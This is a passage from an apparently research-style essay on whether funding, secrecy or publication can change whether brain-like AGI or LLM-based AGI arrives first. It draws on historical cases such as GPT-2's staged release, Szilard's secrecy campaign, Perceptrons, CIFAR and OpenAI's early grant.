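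A funder can decline to pay for research it wants to slow. This takes care, because Byrnes says that almost everyone he can think of who is trying to replace LLMs with something more powerful describes the work in terms that sound like safety, such as "robustness", "controllability" or "interpretability". He believes most of them are sincere. A safety-motivated funder could end up supporting that research if it doesn't look closely at what a project would make possible.

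Withholding a grant can't slow progress by more than the grant would have sped it up, and it usually slows it much less. Suppose a funder had planned to give $10 million a year to brain-like AGI, on top of the $260 million from Astera and Flourish. If those two are the only other funders of this route, AGI is 15 years away and λ is 0.5, withholding the money delays it by a little over three months. But Astera would probably hire the most promising people the funder turned down. If other funders replace nine tenths of the lost work, the delay is about ten days.

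Persuading an existing donor to stop could do far more. Astera provides about $160 million of the $260 million. On the same assumptions, losing that money without replacement would delay brain-like AGI by nine years. Counting the rest of relevant neuroscience as part of the route brings total funding to $1.5 billion a year and cuts the delay to about ten months. Both estimates are too high, because some of Astera's researchers would find other employers. McCaleb would also have to stop believing his programme will make AGI safer.

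Governments have already made larger cuts for reasons unrelated to AGI. Zimmer (2025) reports in The New York Times that Congress cut funding for the BRAIN Initiative, the American programme that helped to pay for MICrONS, by 40 per cent in 2024, and that a further 20 per cent cut followed in 2025. The programme now has about half its earlier budget. The cuts will slow the mapping of whole mouse brains, but they may do little to delay brain-like AGI if researchers already have enough data and still need a theory. Anyone with a graphics card can go on testing ideas from the 100,000 papers that Byrnes mentions.

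## Can publishing or withholding results change the order?

In LLM research, withholding a result seldom delays progress by more than a few months, because other groups soon reproduce it. In brain-like AGI research, withholding a single discovery could in principle delay AGI by years. But very few people will ever make a discovery that important, and nobody knows in advance who they will be.

### How long a secret lasts

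Withholding a result delays its spread until someone else finds, rebuilds or leaks it. The length of that delay depends heavily on how many people are looking. In the earlier illustration, 300 people are searching for the brain's learning algorithm, each equally likely to find it, with an average wait of 15 years. If one of them succeeds and tells nobody, the others will still need about 15 more years on average, because the chance of success is the same every year. If 3,000 people were searching, they would need about 18 months.

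Secrets also leak, because colleagues talk and employees change jobs. The last column of the table is based on the assumption that leaks alone would reveal a secret after five years on average.

| People searching | Average time to rediscovery without leaks | With leaks |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 150 years | 4.8 years |
| 300 | 15 years | 3.8 years |
| 3,000 | 18 months | 14 months |
| 30,000 | 55 days | 53 days |

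Withholding a result makes little difference in a crowded field, because someone else will soon find it, but in a field with few researchers the result stays secret for about as long as the people who know it keep quiet.

Real intervals are probably shorter than the middle column suggests, since several researchers may be close to an answer at once. In 1922, the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 discoveries and inventions that two or more people had made independently. Their list doesn't show how common this is, because they didn't count discoveries that only one person made.

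Some ideas do go undiscovered for a long time. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes gives the example of wheels on suitcases. He also says that causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from correlations, confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework.

Withholding a result delays AGI only if everything else AGI needs is ready before the result is released. If brain-like AGI needs two discoveries and the second is ten years away, withholding the first for five years doesn't delay it.

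### GPT-2's staged release

OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, in February 2019, but released only the smallest of its four versions. It withheld the others because it was worried about fake news, impersonation and spam, not to delay AGI. It released larger versions in May and August, and the full model nine months after the announcement (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*).

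By then, several other groups had built their own. Connor Leahy, an undergraduate in Munich, did most of his work in April and May. In *Replicating GPT2–1.5B*, written under the name ConnorJL, he estimates that it took him 200 hours and €600–800 of his own money. Google let him use its chips for free for the week-long training run. He planned to publish the model on 1 July but changed his mind after talking to other researchers.

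In August, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and that nobody had yet released a full-size version. Soon afterwards, two master's students at Brown University released one. Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues write in *OpenGPT-2* that the students had no previous experience in language modelling. They adapted the code of Grover, a similar model, and used about $50,000 worth of computing from Google. Their model predicted most test texts about as well as OpenAI's did.

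The first private copy took about four months and the first public one about six. But OpenAI had published a paper describing the model, and anyone could study the smaller versions, so the replicators lacked only the training code, the dataset and some details of how OpenAI had cleaned it. These intervals therefore measure how quickly people can rebuild a known design, and discovering an unknown one should take longer.

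The case also shows why secrecy is difficult in a crowded field. Most of the replicators withheld their models, but one group disagreed and made its model public. If six groups each independently have a 90 per cent chance of staying quiet, there is a 53 per cent chance that all of them do. With 30 groups, the chance is 4 per cent.

High costs don't protect a result for long either. Training GPT-2 cost OpenAI about $43,000. In January 2026, the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy trained a model of similar quality in three hours for about $73, according to gu-log's *Karpathy Trained GPT-2 for Just $72* (2026). The cost fell by a factor of about 2.5 each year.

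The staged release of GPT-2 probably had no effect on when LLM-based AGI will arrive. OpenAI could keep improving its own models, and by August the chip company Nvidia had trained a version of GPT-2 more than five times as large. Supporters valued the staged release mainly as practice. Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, which included OpenAI, told MIT Technology Review that it was a useful experiment in deciding when and how to publish risky research.

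### The first reasoning models

OpenAI disclosed less about its first reasoning model, o1, which it released in preview on 12 September 2024. It announced in *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) that large-scale reinforcement learning had taught the model to think through problems step by step, but it did not publish the training recipe, and it hid the model's reasoning from users. "Competitive advantage" was among the reasons OpenAI gave for hiding it, in an explanation quoted in Willison's *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*.

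DeepSeek, a Chinese company, had a smaller reasoning model ready by November, according to *DeepSeek Sharpens Its Reasoning*. On 20 January 2025, 130 days after OpenAI announced o1, DeepSeek released DeepSeek-R1 for anyone to download. Epoch AI judged R1 and o1 about equal. o1 did better on six of the 11 benchmarks for which DeepSeek reported both scores.

DeepSeek also published its method, a form of reinforcement learning. The model attempts each question many times, and training makes it more likely to repeat the attempts that scored above the average for that question. The first version reasoned well, but its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the company fixed this with a few thousand examples of readable reasoning, followed by more training.

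DeepSeek's reasoning training was cheap. Epoch AI estimated that it cost about $1 million, on top of $5 million for the underlying model. DeepSeek later gave figures of $294,000 and about $6 million, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Epoch AI's estimate leaves out salaries and failed experiments, so a newcomer without the recipe would have had to spend more.

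The 130 days understate how long OpenAI kept its method secret, because the company must have had it before announcing o1. But the announcement also gave rivals valuable evidence that this kind of training worked. DeepSeek may not have needed the hint, since Epoch AI notes that DeepSeek had developed most of the ingredients gradually during 2024.

Some people at OpenAI reportedly suspected DeepSeek of training on the outputs of OpenAI's models. DeepSeek denied copying OpenAI's reasoning examples. Lewis Tunstall, an engineer who reviewed the company's paper for *Nature*, told *Scientific American* that he couldn't be certain, but other labs' replications suggested DeepSeek's training method worked without such copying.

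Open models have stayed fairly close to the leading closed ones since then. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months between January and May 2026, and its *Open-weight models* reports six to seven months for cyber capabilities in October. *How far behind are open models?* puts the lag at eight to ten months on private benchmarks, whose questions developers can't see, and four to six months on public ones. Secrecy explains only part of the lag, because developers of open models also have less computing power. ChinaTalk estimates that Chinese companies would be set back about seven months if they could no longer learn from American models and methods, which is a better guide to how much stricter secrecy could add.

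Such secrecy slows the followers, but it does not delay the first LLM-based AGI if the lab that has the secret keeps using it. Publishing a recipe also helps followers most. Huan Sun, an AI researcher at Ohio State University, told Scientific American that R1 might have inspired almost all the work on reinforcement learning for LLMs in 2025. But OpenAI already had its own reasoning model when R1 was released.

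Withholding a discovery can delay LLM-based AGI if nobody else is using it yet. Suppose an academic finds a technique that would make all LLM research 1 per cent faster, tells nobody, and someone else finds it six months later. LLM-based AGI then arrives 1.8 days later than if the academic had published at once. This is a large effect for one person, since spending $100 million a year for ten years would move the date by at most 2.4 days. But techniques that valuable are rare, and outsiders would seldom find one before the labs did.

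### Szilard and the graphite measurements

The best-known case in which secrecy may have changed a rival's technical route comes from nuclear physics. German scientists discovered in late 1938 that uranium atoms can split. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist in New York, realised that if each split released more than one neutron, the neutrons might split more atoms in a chain reaction and make a bomb possible. He asked other physicists not to publish research on this.

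The historian Alex Wellerstein says in Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* that physicists in the United States, Britain and Denmark agreed to secrecy, but Frédéric Joliot-Curie in France did not. Szilard had already detected the extra neutrons, but Joliot-Curie published his own measurement and pointed out that a chain reaction seemed possible. The finding became public because two groups had made it at nearly the same time and only one was willing to keep it secret.

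In *New report* (2015), the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety nonprofit, summarises a study Katja Grace did for it on Szilard's secrecy campaign. According to MIRI, Joliot-Curie's paper prompted several countries to start nuclear weapons programmes. Grace concludes that Szilard's secrecy probably slowed Germany in expectation, but may have made little difference because the German programme fell far behind for unrelated reasons. Wellerstein thinks the campaign mattered more because it got physicists used to having papers reviewed for security, a practice that gradually developed into wartime secrecy.

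Graphite provides the stronger argument for secrecy. A reactor that runs on natural uranium needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons without absorbing too many. The main candidates were graphite and heavy water, which was very scarce. In April 1940, Enrico Fermi and Herbert Anderson measured how readily carbon absorbs neutrons and got an encouragingly low result. Szilard urged Fermi to keep it secret, and it stayed unpublished. Nine months later, the German physicist Walther Bothe got a value more than twice as high, and Germany concentrated on heavy water. A British team had also measured too high a value, but it could compare its result with Fermi's. On the traditional account, Bothe made a mistake that Fermi's figure would have corrected.

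Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) dispute this in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. They reanalysed the wartime measurements with modern data and found that Bothe was right about the graphite he had. Lower neutron absorption is better, and the corrected figure for the German graphite is 7.7 millibarns, compared with 4.1 to 5.5 for the American samples and about 3.2 for pure carbon. Boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly, explains most of the difference.

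In Germany, Wilhelm Hanle independently detected the boron in April 1941, a year after Fermi's measurement. In February 1942, an army review acknowledged the impurity but concluded that making purer carbon was practically impossible. Germany had lost its supply of American petroleum coke, the best raw material, and badly needed other coke for steel. The Americans also nearly gave up on graphite before they found an unusually pure coke in Pennsylvania.

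Park and colleagues do not discuss secrecy, but their findings make it unlikely that secrecy was decisive. If Fermi's figure had been published, Bothe might have learned a year earlier that his graphite was at fault, but he would still have needed better graphite. Germany's own secrecy may have done as much harm. The army circulated reports only to people who needed them, and Bothe apparently never heard directly about Hanle's discovery.

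The two programmes were also very similar. In January 1941, Fermi and Bothe burned graphite samples within two weeks of each other to measure the impurities left in the ash. Both found less than half the absorption they expected, and Szilard and Hanle each suspected that boron had escaped during the burning. When two teams are this close, withholding a result will not gain much time.

Historians disagree about how much the choice of moderator mattered. After the war, Werner Heisenberg, a leading figure in the German programme, blamed Bothe's experiment, and many popular histories repeated this. The historian Mark Walker argues that Germany had no equivalent of the Manhattan Project because officials and scientists thought nuclear weapons could not be ready in time for the war. Physics Today reports that historians generally think secret recordings of the captured German scientists support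 Walker's view. If he is right, Germany would probably not have built a bomb even with good graphite.

### What should researchers publish about the brain?

In 2026, Byrnes and Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a former MIRI researcher, debated which research results are safe to share. Both would like AGI to arrive later and think humanity is badly unprepared for it. The debate began with Benson-Tilsen's argument that research on whole brain emulation would help AI developers long before anyone emulated a person.

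Byrnes asks whether anyone could build AGI without a given result. He complains that safety researchers often publish a discovery because they notice that alignment requires it. If building AGI also requires it, someone else is bound to publish it before AGI exists, so publishing early brings AGI closer without giving safety researchers anything they wouldn't have had anyway.

He himself studies how to design reward functions, which shape a brain-like system's goals. He thinks developers can build AGI without knowing which reward function would make it care about people, and that most of them ignore the question. Research on this would therefore hardly speed up AGI, and might never happen unless safety-motivated people did it. Its time to rediscovery is very long, so publishing it makes a large difference.

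Byrnes makes a similar distinction within neuroscience. The brain's innate drives, such as hunger and loneliness, depend on a few thousand small groups of neurons outside the cortex. Researchers carefully describe about ten of these groups each year, so covering them all at that rate would take centuries. He expects to find the dangerous learning algorithm in the cortex, whose cells and connections thousands of studies have already examined. He doubts that withholding one more dataset about the cortex would add much protection.

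Benson-Tilsen thinks our ignorance of how the brain's algorithms work still gives us a kind of "security-through-obscurity", and he opposes research that would substantially weaken it. The two positions are partly compatible, because most of the data may be public while the explanation is still missing. In that case, publishing a new theory would be far more dangerous than publishing new data.

Benson-Tilsen and Byrnes disagree more sharply about whether harmless research can solve the main problem. Benson-Tilsen thinks work on reward functions is probably safe to publish and worth doing, but that it will fail partly because it is safe. A powerful AI might change itself, and he believes that working out whether its values would survive requires understanding the core of how intelligence works. That understanding would also help people build AGI. Byrnes replies that people leave the world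 to their children without any guarantee about what they will do with it. Benson-Tilsen answers that children inherit human values by being human, whereas an AI built from scratch does not.

Byrnes also argued that nobody could publish on alignment at all if even the faintest risk of hastening AGI ruled a paper out. He pointed to logical induction, a method for assigning sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Benson-Tilsen, who co-wrote the paper that introduced the method, agreed that it failed this standard and said that it probably should not have been published, though he had not thought so at the time. Neither of them named an AI system that uses the method, so he had changed his mind about how much risk is acceptable without admitting to any known harm.

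### Could a whole field keep quiet?

Benson-Tilsen accepts that nobody can stop people from thinking about how intelligence works, but he suggests that treaties, professional norms and social stigma could make them feel afraid or guilty about sharing their ideas. He thinks this could delay AGI significantly, though not forever.

Byrnes considers this extraordinarily unlikely. He says people have warned about AI since Alan Turing, but hardly anyone cared until superintelligence seemed close. Those who now want restrictions mostly want them for LLMs. He also points out that the United States once tried to control the export of an algorithm, but the controls failed in practice and the government lost in court.

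The two men disagree mainly about whether anyone could establish such a norm, and less about what it would achieve. Suppose 15 of the 300 people searching for the brain's algorithm would keep it secret forever if they found it. The average wait for someone to make it public would then rise from 15 years to 15 years and 9 months. If half the field would keep it secret, the wait would double to 30 years. It could be even longer if they also withheld partial results. Byrnes thinks progress on this route depends on researchers who publish their experiments with toy models.

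But the people most likely to follow the norm are those who already worry about AI, and many of them are not looking for the algorithm, so asking those people to withhold results has no effect on the search. Astera, one of the largest groups in the field, favours openness and may not follow the norm.

### When silence matters more than money

A discoverer knows who made the discovery, which a funder has to guess in advance. Suppose someone finds the brain's learning algorithm before LLM-based AGI exists, other people would need two years to turn it into AGI, and LLM-based AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving each year. If the discoverer publishes the algorithm immediately, brain-like AGI has an 81 per cent chance of coming first. If the discoverer keeps it secret and does not use it, the secret lasts 3.8 years on average, as in the table, and the chance falls to 58 per cent.

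No grant considered so far comes close to an effect of 23 percentage points. But before the discovery, each of the 300 searchers has only a small chance of making it and having to choose whether to publish, and LLM-based AGI may arrive first anyway. If one searcher decides in advance to keep the algorithm secret, the chance that brain-like AGI comes first falls by only about 0.03 points. If 15 do, it falls by about 0.4 points. On the same assumptions, paying for 30 more researchers at $30 million a year raises the chance by about 0.9 points at λ = 0.5. Persuading 15 searchers to keep the algorithm secret would therefore cancel roughly half of that increase.

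These numbers are invented, and the results depend heavily on how well people keep secrets. If a secret would leak after one year on average rather than five, the discoverer's silence lowers the chance by about 7 percentage points instead of 23.

An organisation that wants to delay brain-like AGI should probably talk to the few dozen people most likely to find the algorithm. Asking a whole profession to stop publishing would be much less useful. Someone who wants brain-like AGI to come first would gain most by publishing, although the LLM companies could read the paper too.

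Researchers who are unsure whether to publish can also wait, since they can publish a withheld result later but can't take back a published one. Waiting has a bigger downside for research on reward functions. If Byrnes is right that few other people will do this work, safety researchers will go without it for as long as it is withheld.

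## Have small groups changed which approach to AI won before?

Small groups have probably brought successful approaches to AI forward by months or years, but it is hard to find one that changed which approach won. People usually cite three cases. Two researchers published a book in 1969 that supposedly ended research on neural networks. A small Canadian programme helped revive that research after 2004. OpenAI, partly funded by safety-motivated funders, decided early on to train ever larger language models.

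### Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons*

The perceptron was an early neural network that sorted patterns into classes. Whenever it gave a wrong answer, a simple rule adjusted the strengths of its connections. The psychologist Frank Rosenblatt presented it to the press in 1958, with support from the US Office of Naval Research (ONR). Perhaps a hundred groups later experimented with such machines. Their main rivals worked on symbolic AI, in which programmers write explicit rules for manipulating symbols.

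Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who favoured symbolic AI, published *Perceptrons* in 1969. They proved that machines with a single layer of adjustable connections do badly at some simple tasks, such as telling whether a figure is all in one piece, which an ordinary computer program does easily. Networks with more layers can escape these limits, but nobody then had a good way to train them. Minsky and Papert had no proof about these larger networks, only an "intuitive judgement" that extending the perceptron to more layers would be sterile.

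Minsky and Papert's *Perceptrons* was a deliberate attempt to steer AI research. *Historical Sociology of Neural Network Research* (Olazaran, 1991) quotes Minsky as saying that neural-network researchers wanted money for bigger machines but didn't seem to be getting anywhere. Papert later wrote that misguided projects were wasting funding and effort. The two decided to write the book around 1963 and published it in 1969, so it took them at most about a dozen person-years.

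By the time the book appeared, most of their opponents had already left neural-network research. The field was in crisis by 1965 or 1966, according to Olazaran. The group at Stanford Research Institute gave up in 1966, when its funding ran out, and went on to build a robot controlled by symbolic AI. Bernard Widrow, who led another of the main groups, was applying his learning method to antennas and telephone systems. Rosenblatt carried on, but ONR's grants were typically $40,000 to $50,000. ARPA, the military research agency that could give millions, preferred symbolic AI. Marvin Denicoff, who worked at ONR, recalled that Rosenblatt had failed to attract more money well before the book came out.

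Minsky and Papert had more influence than the publication date suggests, because researchers already knew many of their arguments by the mid-1960s. But most readers took the book to prove more than it did. Olazaran (1996), in *A Sociological Study of the Official History of the Perceptrons Controversy*, attributes this to the rise of symbolic AI, which by then had its own institutions, authority and funding. Rosenblatt's colleague David Block objected in 1970 that a single-layer machine was not a typical perceptron and that the larger ones were mostly unexplored. He was right about the larger ones, but hardly any funders were still interested, and Rosenblatt died in 1971.

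Even without the book, neural networks might not have succeeded much earlier. Marshall Yovits, who had funded Rosenblatt at ONR, doubted that more money would have helped, because the technology for building large networks did not exist. The LessWrong discussion of *The Perceptron Controversy* includes a similar argument, that a neural network 20 years earlier would probably have needed more silicon than anyone could afford.

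A reasonable guess is that *Perceptrons*, by Minsky and Papert, delayed today's neural networks by a few years at most. Interest in neural networks revived after 1986, when backpropagation became widely known as a way to train networks with several layers. It faded again in the 1990s, although nobody had published another attack like *Perceptrons*. Neural networks took over only when computers had become thousands of times faster. Without the book, more students might have entered the field in the 1970s and found good training methods sooner, but they would still have had to wait for faster computers.

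### Hinton's Canadian programme

The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) gave Geoffrey Hinton $10,000 in 2003 to write a proposal for a programme called Neural Computation and Adaptive Perception. According to Hinton's *Curriculum Vitae* (2015), CIFAR then granted $2.5 million over five years in 2004 and the same again in 2009, or $500,000 a year, presumably in Canadian dollars. Other accounts put the ten-year total nearer $10 million, which is still very little for a programme whose members went on to win a Nobel Prize and a Turing Award.

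The money mainly brought people together. Early members included Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and Andrew Ng (Sandusky, 2024, *Long-time CIFAR Fellow Geoffrey Hinton awarded 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics*). The programme ran several workshops a year and, from 2005, a summer school that began with 28 participants. More than 2,700 people have attended the school or its successors.

The best-known success came in 2012, when Hinton and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, entered a network called AlexNet in a contest to identify objects in photographs. It got 15 per cent of the answers wrong, compared with 26 per cent for the runner-up. They trained it for about a week on two graphics processors made for video games, using 1.2 million labelled photographs from ImageNet, a collection that Fei-Fei Li's group had assembled.

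Computing power and data probably mattered more than CIFAR's money. The institute supported Hinton from 1987 to 1998, but neural networks remained a minority interest. It began supporting him again in 2004, and neural networks became the dominant approach during this second period, when he had far more computing power and data to work with. Toronto Life dates the turning point to about 2009, when computers became powerful enough to handle huge amounts of data.

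The methods also suggest this. In 2006, Hinton and colleagues published a way to pretrain deep networks one layer at a time, which revived a good deal of interest in them. But AlexNet didn't use it, and ordinary backpropagation was sufficient with enough data and a few improvements.

Other people were close behind. Hinton's programme held a workshop on graphics processors in May 2011. That year, a Swiss group that included Jürgen Schmidhuber used them to train networks that won image-recognition contests. Someone else would probably have done the same with ImageNet within a year or two.

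Hinton would also have kept working without the programme. From 2002, the Canadian government paid $1.4 million over seven years for his research chair. The Gatsby Foundation, a British charity, was also willing to support neural networks, and had committed £10 million for 1998 to 2008, mainly for a research unit that Hinton founded in London. CIFAR made more difference by connecting researchers scattered across several countries, which other funders were less likely to pay for. If these connections brought the revival forward by even one year, CIFAR's few million dollars had a very large effect.

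A small academic group also built ImageNet, so the role of data is partly another example of what a small group can do. The processors, however, existed because millions of people bought them to play games, and no research funder of CIFAR's size could have paid to develop them.

### OpenAI's bet on larger models

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit, with $1 billion in pledges from Elon Musk and others, some of whom were worried about AI risk. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $30 million over three years (*OpenAI General Support*, 2017). OpenAI has since said it received a little over $130 million in total donations, so this grant made up nearly a quarter of them.

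Open Philanthropy expected most of the grant's benefit to come from a partnership in which its executive director, Holden Karnofsky, joined OpenAI's board and helped to oversee its safety work. The foundation was not trying to help language models win. Google researchers published the transformer three months after the grant, and OpenAI was then best known for training programs to play games. The foundation was looking for leading companies that aimed to build transformative AI, and OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best. It thought Vicarious, Dileep George's brain-inspired company, might also qualify, but Vicarious disclosed too little about its research for the foundation to be sure.

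OpenAI released its first GPT model in June 2018 and then made its models much larger. Other companies were doing the same, as the number of parameters (the adjustable values in a network) in some leading models shows:

| Model | Developer | Date | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Google | October 2018 | 0.34 billion |
| GPT-2 | OpenAI | February 2019 | 1.5 billion |
| Megatron-LM | Nvidia | August 2019 | 8.3 billion |
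| Turing-NLG | Microsoft | February 2020 | 17 billion |
| GPT-3 | OpenAI | May 2020 | 175 billion |

These figures give a rough estimate of OpenAI's lead. Between August 2019 and February 2020, the size of the largest model from any other company doubled. At that pace, someone else would have reached 175 billion parameters around October 2021, about 17 months after GPT-3. If the trend starts from BERT instead, sizes doubled about every three months, and the estimated lead is about half a year.

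People who think OpenAI made little difference can point out that Google had invented the transformer and had far more money. Training GPT-3 probably cost a few million dollars, which any large technology company could have afforded. By 2018, several research groups had shown that pretraining on ordinary text improved performance on many language tasks, so the basic idea was public.

But Google had all these advantages and still didn't build GPT-3 first. Many researchers at the time doubted that size alone would achieve much. In January 2020, an OpenAI team published measurements showing that a model's errors fall predictably as its size, data and computing power grow, and this gave companies a reason to pay for much larger models. The other developers in the table had also seen OpenAI's earlier work. Without it, they might have moved more slowly than the table suggests, and the delay could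 have been two years or more.

It is even harder to say how much of this was due to the grant. Defenders argue that OpenAI would certainly have existed without it. Other donors might have given more, or OpenAI might have created its for-profit arm and sought investment before 2019. Critics reply that such research is a gamble and that extra money buys more attempts. If each $1 million experiment had a 1 per cent chance of an impressive result, $100 million would give a 63 per cent chance of at least one, and $130 million a 73 per cent chance. An organisation without an impressive result might still have found investors, but on worse terms.

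Suppose OpenAI brought LLMs forward by one year, and there was a 10 per cent chance that it could not have done so without the grant. Then the $30 million brought LLMs forward by about five weeks on average, whereas a billion dollars now would bring them forward by at most 2.4 days. If the defenders are right, the grant's effect was close to zero. In either case, some of the gain may have disappeared later as other companies used up ideas they would have reached anyway.

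Safety-motivated researchers may have contributed more than safety-motivated donors. Dario Amodei was an OpenAI researcher and an adviser to the foundation when it made the grant. He later helped lead the work on GPT-2 and GPT-3, before co-founding Anthropic. OpenAI could have replaced the $30 million more easily than the few people who believed in larger models and knew how to build them. Some of the same people also developed the training from human feedback whose effects are still disputed.

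### Increasing returns and lock-in

The economist Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how a small early advantage can decide a contest between technologies. In his model, people arrive one at a time and choose between technologies A and B. Half of them naturally prefer A and half prefer B, but everyone also benefits from choosing what earlier people chose, because a popular technology has better tools and more people who understand it. Arthur called this increasing returns. Someone who naturally prefers B chooses it only if

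b − a > r × (n_A − n_B)

Here b − a is how much better B suits that person, n_A and n_B are the numbers of people who have already chosen each technology, and r is the benefit from each earlier user. Once A's lead is large enough, even people who prefer B choose A, so its lead keeps growing, which is called lock-in. Which technology wins can depend on who happened to arrive first, and the winner may not be the better one.

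For example, suppose b − a is 50 for those who prefer B, the preference for A is equally strong, and r is 1. Either technology then wins as soon as it is 50 users ahead. When the two are level, each has an even chance, and recruiting ten extra users for B raises its chance to 60 per cent. If A already leads by 1,000, ten extra users do not change the outcome, and it would take more than 950 to give B a chance again.

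Economists disagree about how often people get stuck with a worse technology. Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis examined the standard example, the QWERTY keyboard, and found little good evidence that the rival Dvorak layout was better. The same doubt applies to AI, because nobody knows how well an abandoned approach would have done with the winner's resources.

*The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) argues that an approach to computing research can succeed because it suits the available machines and software, whether or not it is the best idea. An approach that doesn't suit them can look like a failure for decades. Symbolic AI suited the computers of the 1960s, which carried out one instruction at a time. Neural networks need many simple calculations at once, and they prospered after demand from video game players had funded chips that could do this.

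### Does lock-in help a small actor now?

The period when a small push could greatly affect LLMs has probably ended. Companies have built data centres and software around them, and people have built careers on them. Hooker argues that specialised chips make it increasingly expensive to try anything else. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) warns that chips designed for transformers could hold back text diffusion, another way for a network to generate language, which lacks efficient hardware. Text diffusion is a fairly close relative of today's LLMs, so an approach with a completely different learning algorithm may face a worse problem.

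Researchers have some influence over hardware too. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) recommends writing algorithms for new kinds of chips before the chips are widely available, which gives manufacturers a reason to produce them. One of its examples is hardware for sparse networks, in which most connections are absent, as they are in the brain. A small funder could afford to support this work, but a chip company is unlikely to change its plans for a few dozen researchers while LLM developers are spending hundreds of billions of dollars.

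But brain-like AGI won't need special chips if Byrnes is right that one gaming graphics card is enough. Such cards work best on regular blocks of numbers, so they might run a sparse, irregular network inefficiently. If a card ran at only 1 per cent of its full speed, a developer would need about a hundred of them, which a small laboratory could still afford. Developers of brain-like AGI could also use chips and coding agents that LLM companies have paid to develop, just as neural network researchers used graphics cards developed for video games.

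Arthur's inequality suggests that a small actor cannot noticeably reduce the LLMs' lead, n_A − n_B, but could make a discovery that raises b, the value of the alternative. If a brain-like program did something valuable that LLMs cannot, it would attract researchers and investors despite the lead. Symbolic AI had most of the money and prestige for decades, and lost both once neural networks clearly worked better. So lock-in is probably a much bigger obstacle for a weak alternative than for a strong one.

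Early effort may have more effect on the choice among brain-like designs, because none has won yet. A funder could influence which theories, software and training courses new researchers start with, much as CIFAR's summer school did. That might determine what kind of brain-like AGI people build, and how much its designers focus on safety, without changing whether it comes before LLM-based AGI.

Even this field is more crowded than Hinton's was. In 2004, a programme of $500,000 a year was enough to bring together many of the leading researchers in neural networks. The same amount today would equal about 0.2 per cent of what Astera and Flourish spend. To have a similar influence now, a funder would have to spend much more or find an idea that the existing laboratories have overlooked.

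### The pushes nobody remembers

These groups also had influence without being able to control which approach it helped. Minsky and Papert wanted symbolic AI to prevail, but in the long run it lost. CIFAR's programme set out to discover how the brain learns and to build machines that learn as people do, but its members developed methods that became the foundation of LLMs. Sutskever, who helped build AlexNet, later co-founded OpenAI. The $30 million grant was meant to make a leading AI company safer, and any help it gave language models was a side effect. In all three cases, the people involved would have had trouble predicting which approach they were helping.

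These cases are also famous because something important followed. Denicoff told Olazaran that he had often heard researchers say they would have succeeded with one more year or one more million dollars. Most of them were presumably wrong, and few people now remember their projects. In hindsight, Rosenblatt seems to have deserved more money, partly because neural networks eventually worked. Judging small programmes by CIFAR's example means picking a winner after the fact and leaving out cases like the brain-inspired projects that have so far given AI little.

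A small programme could be worth funding even if it is unlikely to succeed. Suppose it costs $5 million and, if it succeeds, brings an approach forward by two years. Ordinary spending of $5 million on the brain-like route would gain about 1.2 days, based on the earlier estimate of 24 days per $100 million. The small programme would gain more time on average if its chance of success were above roughly one in 600. Nobody has counted the failures, so CIFAR's programme may have been one success among 50 similar attempts or among 5,000.

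## When would an attempt to steer backfire?

An attempt to steer AI backfires if it leaves its backers worse off, by their own standards, than doing nothing. The oldest worry is that funders who support whole brain emulation because they think it is safe will get brain-like AGI instead. A newer one is that campaigns and laws aimed at LLMs will push people and money towards the brain-like route. Pressure on LLMs could do far more damage than a grant for emulation, because moving even 1 per cent of AI research spending to brain-like AGI could double the effort on it.

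### Why supporters of emulation changed their minds

Whole brain emulation was once popular among people who worried about AI. Salamon reported in *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?* (2011) that the vast majority of participants at a workshop during the 2009 Singularity Summit, a conference on the future of AI, thought emulation would allow a safer route to AGI. An emulated person would at least start with human values.

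In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Carl Shulman, Anna Salamon put the American lead in building the atomic bomb at four years. She argued that if a country with a similar lead got emulations first and ran them a thousand times faster than a brain, the emulations would have 4,000 years of thinking time to work out how to build other AI safely.

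Salamon was least certain that anyone could make emulation come first. Emulation needs computing power, brain imaging and computational neuroscience, and she thought neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, so a funder could help there. But she noted that progress in all three would also speed up brain-like AI.

The Singularity Institute, which later became MIRI, held another workshop after the 2011 summit. Salamon and Luke Muehlhauser wrote the report, which is quoted in the LessWrong discussion *What is the value of strategy vs. object-level progress*. The participants gave only a 14 per cent chance of a good outcome if AI that programmers had designed themselves came first. They still concluded that humanity should not accelerate emulation technology, and their most important tiebreaker was that doing so would probably bring superintelligence sooner.

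One reader doubted that brain-inspired AI would come before emulation. He argued that understanding how neurons work brings engineers about as close to building a mind as understanding how transistors work. Another replied that evolution has already arranged neurons into something intelligent, so engineers have an example to copy and could start with the simpler parts.

Bostrom took a similar view in 2014, writing in The Conversation that attempts at emulation would "probably spill over into neuromorphic AI" before they produced even a distorted copy of a human mind. He disliked this because people could build such an AI without fully understanding it. Eth notes that Bostrom considered neuromorphic AI the least safe of the three pathways to AGI.

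Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* is more open to promoting emulation. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group summary of the relevant chapter, promoting emulation is more attractive to someone who doubts that people can solve the AI control problem, worries less about brain-inspired AI, and expects emulation and AI to arrive at about the same time. But emulation might only postpone the danger, because people or the emulations themselves could still build another kind of AI, which would carry its own risk.

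### Benson-Tilsen's argument

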